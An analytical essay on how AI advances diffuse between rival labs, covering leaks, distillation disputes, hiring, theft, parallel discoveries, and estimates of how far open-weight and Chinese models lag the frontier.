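The actual figure seems to be lower. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic's best model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, studies had found no clear gain. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, but also that the effect of each point is growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

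Below the 15 percent threshold, the more advanced of two labs with equal staff and compute would gain points slightly more slowly, because its remaining problems are harder and its better AI doesn't fully make up for that. In the gap equation, η would be negative.

Even above the threshold, a lead would grow without limit only if self-improvement added to it faster than leaks reduced it. If we combine these estimates with Gan's leak rate of 10.6 percent a month, and assume that doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery, each index point would have to make research about 33 percent more productive for that to happen. Followers could therefore keep up even in an industry with self-sustaining acceleration.

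All these thresholds depend on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimated from Anthropic's survey, and the threshold for a runaway lead to about 16 percent. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent a point. It is unclear whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration, but a runaway lead looks further off, unless leaks are much slower than Gan assumes.

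The feedback could also stall for lack of compute, since AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Or it could stay narrow, because AI may become much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other work. A leader could then pull far ahead in coding while followers kept up in other areas.

### What if leaks help the leader too?

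In the gap equation, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower, but OpenAI can also use DeepSeek's published algorithm. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this two-way exchange with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. The number is above one if an improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one, and progress then sustains itself. If the next improvement is smaller, the effect dies out.

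Suppose an improvement at either of two labs leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large at the same lab and, through leaks, one 0.5 times as large at the other. Together the labs have a reproduction number of 1.1, so each round of improvements is a tenth larger than the last, whereas either lab alone would have a reproduction number of 0.6 and its improvements would shrink. Leaks can therefore start a self-sustaining acceleration that neither lab could start alone. The acceleration wouldn't necessarily last, because in Burtsev's model new ideas become harder to find until the reproduction number falls below one again.

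Burtsev compares closed labs with labs that exchange ideas freely and with rival blocs that try harder but learn from each other slowly. All the parameters are illustrative.

| | Research effort | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In Burtsev's model, labs that exchange ideas reach superintelligence first, although they put in the least effort. But this result depends heavily on the effort levels Burtsev chose. He assumes that open exchange reduces effort by only a fifth, whereas in the small model full diffusion cut each firm's research by three quarters. Since time in his model is almost inversely proportional to effort, with a cut that large AGI would take around 30 years under open exchange, about three times as long as with closed labs.

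## By what routes does a frontier advance reach rival firms?

The leak rate δ covers everything a follower learns from the leader. A follower may read the leader's papers, hire its engineers or train on its model's answers, and each leaves it with a different amount of work. The times in this table are rough judgements based on the cases described below.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it must still supply | How soon it can help |
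|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | A method, usually with gaps | Compute, data and the skill to fill the gaps | Weeks to months |
| Demonstration | Knowledge that something works | The method, and everything needed to carry it out | Months |
| Open weights | A working model | Hardware, and training for any improvements | Days |
| Distillation | Examples of what a model can do | A capable model of its own and compute to train it | Days to weeks |
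| Hiring | Know-how, including what failed | Compute, data and the rest of a team | Months |
| Shared suppliers and investors | Hints about plans, or methods under licence | Nearly everything, if it gets only hints | Varies |
| Theft | Code, designs or weights | Hardware and the skill to use them | Days for weights, longer for designs |

### How did reasoning models spread?

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it showed rivals what it had achieved but not how. It named reinforcement learning as the method, published graphs of rising accuracy, and gave a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It withheld the algorithm, the training problems, and the way it scored the model's attempts.

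Rivals had to work these out for themselves. One popular guess was that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade every step of the reasoning. Another was that o1 searched through many possible next steps, as a chess program does. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported in its R1 paper that it couldn't make either work well at scale. It had more success with a simpler approach, scoring only the final answer and letting the model find its own way of reasoning. When DeepSeek applied this to V3, its new general model, accuracy on the AIME rose from 16 to 71 percent. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more training stages to make R1, including one on about 800,000 selected examples.

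DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online ten weeks after the o1 preview, and Alibaba followed a week later. In January 2025, another Chinese firm, Moonshot AI, presented a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Like R1, Kimi k1.5 was trained without step-by-step grading or tree search. Both firms had reached much the same simplification within about four months of seeing o1.

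A demonstration can evidently spread an advance quickly, but these firms already had nearly everything else they needed. DeepSeek had a strong base model, thousands of chips and plenty of mathematics problems with known answers, so it could tell quickly whether an idea was working. It had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. The release of o1 probably added confidence that a large training run would be worthwhile. A firm without a good base model would have learned the same thing from OpenAI's graphs but could have done little with it.

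DeepSeek's paper reduced the guesswork for imitators but did not explain everything. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes applying the published algorithm to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first attempt scored 30 percent on the AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47 percent for the same model. The researchers reached 50 percent after making several changes to the training procedure, which they also published. DeepSeek had reached 72.6 percent by distilling R1 into the same model, so for a small model, copying R1's outputs worked much better than repeating its training.

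### Do leading labs still publish their methods?

Frontier AI firms publish much less than they used to. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 in 2020 gave the model's size and the sources of its training data. The company's GPT-4 report in 2023 withheld the size, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months.

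Leading labs still publish results that show what their models can do. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture in theoretical computer science. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported that an internal research version of Claude had found it. Anyone can study the proof, but it doesn't explain how to train a model that could find another, so for rival developers such a paper is closer to a demonstration than to published research.

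Firms that release their weights, such as DeepSeek, have tended to describe their training in more detail, so the open literature may now help the leaders at least as much as it helps the followers.

A rival firm can build on an open-weight model without paying for the original training. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own further training.

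### How much do rivals gain from distillation?

In distillation, the student model can learn skills that are visible in the teacher model's answers, but its developer doesn't get the teacher's weights or training method. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for the answer to a difficult question once and can then reuse it.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. According to one of these documents, by November 2024, two months after o1's release, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers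 dependent on other firms' breakthroughs.

In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale, in breach of the companies' terms. In February OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' capabilities, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. The requests concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

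These numbers are small compared with the amount of text used in a model's initial training. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. But later stages of training need far fewer examples. DeepSeek used 800,000 in one stage of R1's training. MiniMax's exchanges are about 16 times that number, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of it. Distillation on MiniMax's scale could considerably shape a model's coding skills, though it couldn't replace the base model.

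Anthropic can count the requests it received, but it can't see what the other labs did with the answers. It also competes with these labs and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so shouldn't count as evidence that the limits have failed.

### Does distillation explain China's progress?

In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three firms that Anthropic named, of distillation. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

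Their account of R1 is unconvincing. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but most of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1. Those models may have contributed to later updates but can't have contributed to the version DeepSeek released in January 2025. The list also leaves out o1, the obvious model to copy. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in V3's training data contained some. Those outputs could have helped V3. But the jump from 16 to 71 percent on the AIME came from training that checked answers against known solutions, which doesn't require another model's outputs.

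The agencies make a better point about money when they note that DeepSeek's often-quoted $5.6 million for training V3 excludes the cost of acquiring distilled data. The figure also excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's own report.

A similar dispute arose over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that his company had trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation political and pointed out that copyright doesn't protect a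 model's output.

Xian's dates make the gap look shorter than it was, because Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9. Five weeks is still very little time to train a large model from scratch, so Fable can't account for most of K3's abilities. But it is long enough to add distilled examples near the end of training, and MiniMax's response to a new Claude model shows how fast a lab can start collecting them. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one case of illicit distillation that involved a model of Fable's class. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in a campaign against its models, though Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

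China has rejected the claims about Moonshot and insists that its AI industry progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). But at a private meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, Reuters reports. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

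Judging by their own papers, Chinese researchers have almost certainly trained models on the outputs of American models. It is much less certain that this is the main reason for China's progress. A convincing test would compare the same Chinese model trained with and without those outputs, and only the developers could run it.

### Hiring

Most of the leading American labs are in California, where courts generally don't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can easily take their unwritten knowledge to another lab. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

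In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers, several of whom had worked on reasoning models. It made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. Even with experienced people and Meta's huge supply of chips, the lab took about nine months to release its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

A firm may legally hire a rival's engineers but not take its documents, and it is often hard to prove where the knowledge came from. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files when he was about to join OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had recruited xAI employees to get trade secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the original complaint against OpenAI because it described misconduct by the employees but not by the company, and let xAI amend it.

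### Suppliers, investors and theft

AI labs pay outside firms to write and grade training examples, and these orders reveal which skills a lab is trying to improve. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of one such supplier, Scale AI. Google, a major customer, reportedly planned to take its business elsewhere. A rival that learned about Google's orders would know which skills to work on but would still have to do the work itself.

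Investors can learn much more. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and develops its own models. An agreement in October 2025 gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. This transfer could be very valuable, but it doesn't count toward θ because Microsoft paid for it.

Theft gives a rival the same kind of access without payment. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train AI. Prosecutors said he had been setting up his own AI company in China. Stolen weights would be useful immediately to anyone with enough hardware, whereas chip designs are useful only to someone who can get the chips made, which takes years. After a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5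 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the company's security didn't seem good enough to protect dangerous capabilities.

### What slows diffusion?

A firm that keeps its advances secret delays its rivals, but their secrets can delay it too. *A small observation about the AI arms race* points out that if labs stopped leaking, their combined knowledge could produce much better models than any one lab could build alone. Suppose three labs have each found a different way to halve the compute needed for training. If the savings multiply, a lab that knew all three methods would need only an eighth as much. Capabilities could therefore jump suddenly if secretive labs agreed to cooperate late in a race.

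Some knowledge doesn't reach rivals even when a lab wants to share it. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its algorithm, but the ByteDance team still fell 17 points short on its first attempt. Much of the skill in training a model lies in small choices that nobody thinks to record. Followers can rediscover these by experiment, but that takes time and chips.

Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips either. Anthropic argues that even collecting outputs at scale takes advanced chips, and the student model still has to be trained and served to customers. But scarce compute may hold followers back less than the price of a frontier model suggests. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that firms can cheaply match the best models about six months later, and will probably be able to indefinitely. One reason is that each further gain in capability takes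 a much larger increase in compute, so a firm can spend far less without falling far behind.

Their other reason is that algorithms keep improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a firm that waits six months needs 42 percent less compute to train the same model. If it grows tenfold a year, the firm needs 68 percent less. But the leader can use the same efficiency gains to train better models, and if the follower makes those gains through its own research, they aren't diffusion.

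A lab can also keep its best model for internal use. Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, and they may not know what it can do. According to a remark quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic was using Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it. Rivals can still learn about an unreleased model by hiring the lab's staff or stealing its files. Delaying release also costs the lab sales, which is a net loss unless the model is more valuable as a research tool than as a product.

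### When two labs find the same thing

Firms sometimes make the same breakthrough independently at about the same time. This parallel discovery looks like very fast diffusion to an outsider who sees only release dates.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The conjecture holds that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an n-by-n table in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. For some positive constant c, which may differ between the proofs, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

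Anthropic: exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c(log n)^(5/4))

For any fixed k, n^k equals exp(k log n). Both expressions eventually exceed this, because they raise log n to a power greater than 1. Either result therefore proves the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger.

The proofs appeared about four hours apart. According to 张, they share some ideas but differ in several key steps, and both came with versions that a computer can check. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, since each proof uses a difficult compression step and then a classic argument called diagonalisation. Copying seems unlikely, because four hours is very little time to produce a different proof and a formal version of it, and a copier would have had little reason to publish a weaker result. OpenAI may have hurried to publish after seeing Anthropic's paper, but that would have changed only when it announced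 its discovery.

But the two companies had related starting points. Their models were trained on much the same mathematical literature, and both companies had strong reasoning models partly because OpenAI had shown in 2024 that such models worked. Knowledge that has already spread between firms can make them more likely to reach the same discovery separately later.

An earlier case lies between the two. OpenAI's AI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Zvi reports in *AI #170* that an Anthropic researcher then tried the problem on Mythos, which solved it too, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. Mythos could clearly find a solution, but Anthropic had the benefit of knowing from OpenAI's success that the conjecture was false and that the problem was within reach of AI.

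Parallel discovery makes θ easy to overestimate. Suppose a breakthrough's value halves every twelve weeks and a rival copies it after four weeks, when 79 percent of the value is left. If the rival's own research would have produced the same breakthrough after ten weeks, it would have got 56 percent anyway. The leak therefore gained the rival only 23 percentage points, plus any research costs it saved.

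The difference matters because parallel discovery gives firms no reason to wait. A lab that stops its research can still benefit from a leak, but it can't make a parallel discovery. A lab that expects its rivals to find the same thing next week has good reason to hurry, as in a patent race. So an industry where rivals match every breakthrough within weeks could still have a θ near zero and be racing hard.

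## How far behind are the followers, and how much of the gap is secret knowledge?

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other developer had a better model for about a year. The programmer Simon Willison, who reviews the field every December, knew of no better model at the end of 2023. A year later he counted 18 organisations with models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena.

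Followers now usually take months to catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models already had. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. About six months earlier, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) had extended the trend on one benchmark and predicted that the lag would reach zero on that date. The forecast was partly a joke, and Doubleword warned that one benchmark gives an incomplete picture.

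### The leaders and the followers

The leading closed labs are close together on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that score two weeks later, and Anthropic came within half a point of it in April. Meta's Muse Spark, also from April, scored 155.1, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both exceeded two months earlier. The error range for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 154.4 to 164.9, so the order of these labs is uncertain.

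In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at four months, up from three in October 2025. Tech Jack Solutions gives the eight-point gap a 90 percent range of 7 to 11. Lags in particular skills are often longer. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking as of October.

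The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) compares American with Chinese models and finds a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it eight months behind. A November headline put Chinese models up to nine months behind (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open models with closed ones mostly means comparing Chinese models with American ones. But keeping a model closed doesn't seem to bring a Chinese lab nearer the frontier. In spring 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through Alibaba's service, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6.

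### From scores to months

Raschka and *How far behind is open-source AI?* both calculate the lag in calendar time, which is very sensitive to small differences in score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 five months before Kimi came out. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points lower, the comparison would have been with GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Kimi's error range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is higher than the score of any model then on sale.

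The method also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is now. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was only 3.4 months behind, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

An extreme case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, Zvi reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. Any follower that scored above 1 percent in November was therefore less than eight months behind, whether it scored 2 percent or 70. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the setup affected scores more than the developer did.

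CAISI uses a method from educational testing, in which models are like students and tasks are like exam questions. If a model has ability A and a task has difficulty D, the model succeeds with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(A − D)))

CAISI estimates every A and D together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 succeeds 93 percent of the time. CAISI also draws trend lines through the best American and Chinese models and finds that the American line is about eight months ahead.

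CAISI's estimate of the lag is longer partly because of the tasks it chose. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on all three tests, so no model could score much higher. In hacking and abstract reasoning, which make up two fifths of the total, GPT-5.5 led by more than 30 percentage points.

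Cloutier and colleagues compare open and closed models era by era, because a benchmark that separated the best models in 2023 may be of little use for comparing those of 2026. They point out that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work despite its fame, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

### Six lags for one model

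Several organisations tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time, so their results show how much the choice of test matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
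|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own assessment of coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all skills | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

AISI's long attack has 32 steps on a simulated company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model must sustain a plan through every step, so a weakness at any stage can stop it. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it lacks persistence.

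AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so GLM-5.2's result seemed to show followers catching up. But AISI warned that this result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag suggests that they didn't.

### Why do followers do worse on unfamiliar tests?

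Chinese and open-weight models tend to look better on tests that their developers can see. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

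Software engineering gives a cleaner comparison because CAISI has both a public and a private test of it. In the public test, models fix problems in real programs. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. In the private test, models rewrite a program in another language, and DeepSeek scored 44 and Claude 60. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked tests afterward to make DeepSeek look weak.

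Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the answers may have got into the training data. Distillation would have a similar effect if a student model learned its teacher's answers to common kinds of question but not the ability to handle new ones. Because these explanations predict the same pattern, we can't use the difference between public and private scores to work out how much a lab distilled. The private test may also be harder in ways that favour the leaders.

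The same difficulty arises with the latest Artificial Analysis ranking. An earlier version of the index put Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software projects, research tasks, harder reasoning and more non-public questions, and the model fell to twelfth. 祁 thinks the new tests are closer to what customers need. But because the company made the changes together, the fall doesn't show whether Kimi had trouble with non-public questions or with hard ones.

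Lags also differ by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, presented in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in LM Arena's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30.

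A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI 2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best models did so about 20 times on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the leaders finished it six or seven times. K3 had nearly caught up in what it could do at least once, but it was still far behind in reliability.

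Similar reversals occur in other skills. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, but a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* notes that it did worse on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2.

All these comparisons leave out models that labs keep to themselves, and usually those that only a few customers can use. In CAISI's July tests of exploiting browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, scored 57 percent. Counting Mythos Preview as part of the frontier widens GLM-5.2's gap on this test from 20 percentage points to 36.

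### How much is compute and how much is "secret sauce"?

A follower may trail because it has fewer chips, because the leader keeps useful methods secret, or because one of its models turned out badly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by three researchers at MIT, estimates how much each of these matters, using a sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard, and the proprietary models come from other lists.

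They measure performance by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens and by six. If y is the score after a correction for guessing, their regression is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to it, which would raise a model's chance of a right answer from 50 percent to 69 percent. The period term is the same for all models released within the same nine months to a year, so it represents progress that all developers share. The developer term is the same for all of one firm's models and represents that firm's secret knowledge. The remainder is specific to each model.

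Dividing any of the last three terms by 0.79 converts it to an equivalent amount of compute, in powers of ten. Shared progress between the first period and the last came to 0.69, so a developer at the end needed 7.5 times less compute for the same score. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Within a single firm, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to get the same result.

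Over the whole sample, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores and differences between individual models explain 47 percent. Developer-specific methods explain roughly 14 to 18 percent, which leaves a few percent for shared progress. Shared progress can still be important, because an improvement that every developer adopts raises all their scores but explains little about why one model beats another. Compute varies far more between models, by a factor of over 1,300 between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

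The study then examines change at the frontier by comparing the top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It also compares the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent, which were Google's Flan UL2 in the first period and Nvidia's Minitron 4B in the last.

| | Frontier model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
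| Score | 30% to 85% | 17% to 18% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times as much | One fiftieth as much |
| Effect of compute on log odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of the single model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change, as reported | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. It explains 77 percent of the first model's performance and 88 percent of the last one's. Below the frontier, better methods made up for a large cut in compute, and secret methods contributed about as much as shared ones. This evidence suggests that a firm needs chips to build the best model, and that its secrets mainly help it build lesser models with less compute.

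### How firm are these shares?

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI never published. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's equally speculative figure for the later Grok 4. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, and the regression otherwise stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the improvement. The researchers also repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute was estimated, and again found that compute mattered most.

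Estimates of secret sauce are least precise for the firms whose secrets matter most. The regression estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error implies a 95 percent range from one fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain, while those for Microsoft and Nvidia are much more precise.

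The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their performance depends on compute used while answering, for which the researchers had no data. When the researchers included these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. The main results therefore omit the best-known breakthrough of the period, which spread between firms within months.

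Finally, the researchers' definition of secret sauce includes the use of teacher models, so some of what the regression counts as a developer's own technique came from other models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, which may help explain Microsoft's high efficiency. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result on that model's outputs. The study's compute figure seems to cover only that final training. Training the larger model took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about six times what Flan UL2 needed, so much of the fiftyfold saving came from reusing a model that had already been trained. Training on another model's outputs can spread knowledge between firms, so part of the measured secret sauce may be knowledge that spread this way.

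### Why a lab that knows everything can still be behind

Even if methods spread completely between labs, differences in compute would still leave a gap. So if compute explains most of the gap at the frontier, that doesn't mean little knowledge spreads between labs.

In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, GPT-5. They scored 140.8 and 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. This nine-point gap is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026, even though the same company made both models and presumably could have used any of its methods in either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute to train. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to give away a model as good as the one it was selling.

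A rough calculation shows how long a lag compute alone could produce. Suppose every lab's training compute grows fivefold a year and everyone shares methods that become three times as efficient. Each lab's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A follower with one Rth of the leader's chips reaches the leader's present level after

12 × ln(R)/ln(15) months

If R is 10, the lag is ten months, although the follower learns every method on the day the leader finds it.

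Some followers catch up faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5. The formula would put it almost 11 months behind, but it came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Moonshot may have had efficient methods of its own or gained from distillation, or the estimate of GPT-5's compute may be too high. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think distillation is the only explanation for Chinese labs' progress with less compute.

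Compute can also affect diffusion. If a method works only in very large training runs, a lab that can't afford one gains nothing from learning about it. θ is then low for that lab even though the method isn't secret.

### Can anyone measure θ from this?

Dividing shared progress by all progress in methods in the secret-sauce study gives a crude estimate of θ. The result is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 70 percent, at the frontier and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8), or 47 percent, below it. The small model's threshold was 0.60 with its illustrative numbers, so these estimates would imply a public-goods problem at the frontier and a race below it.

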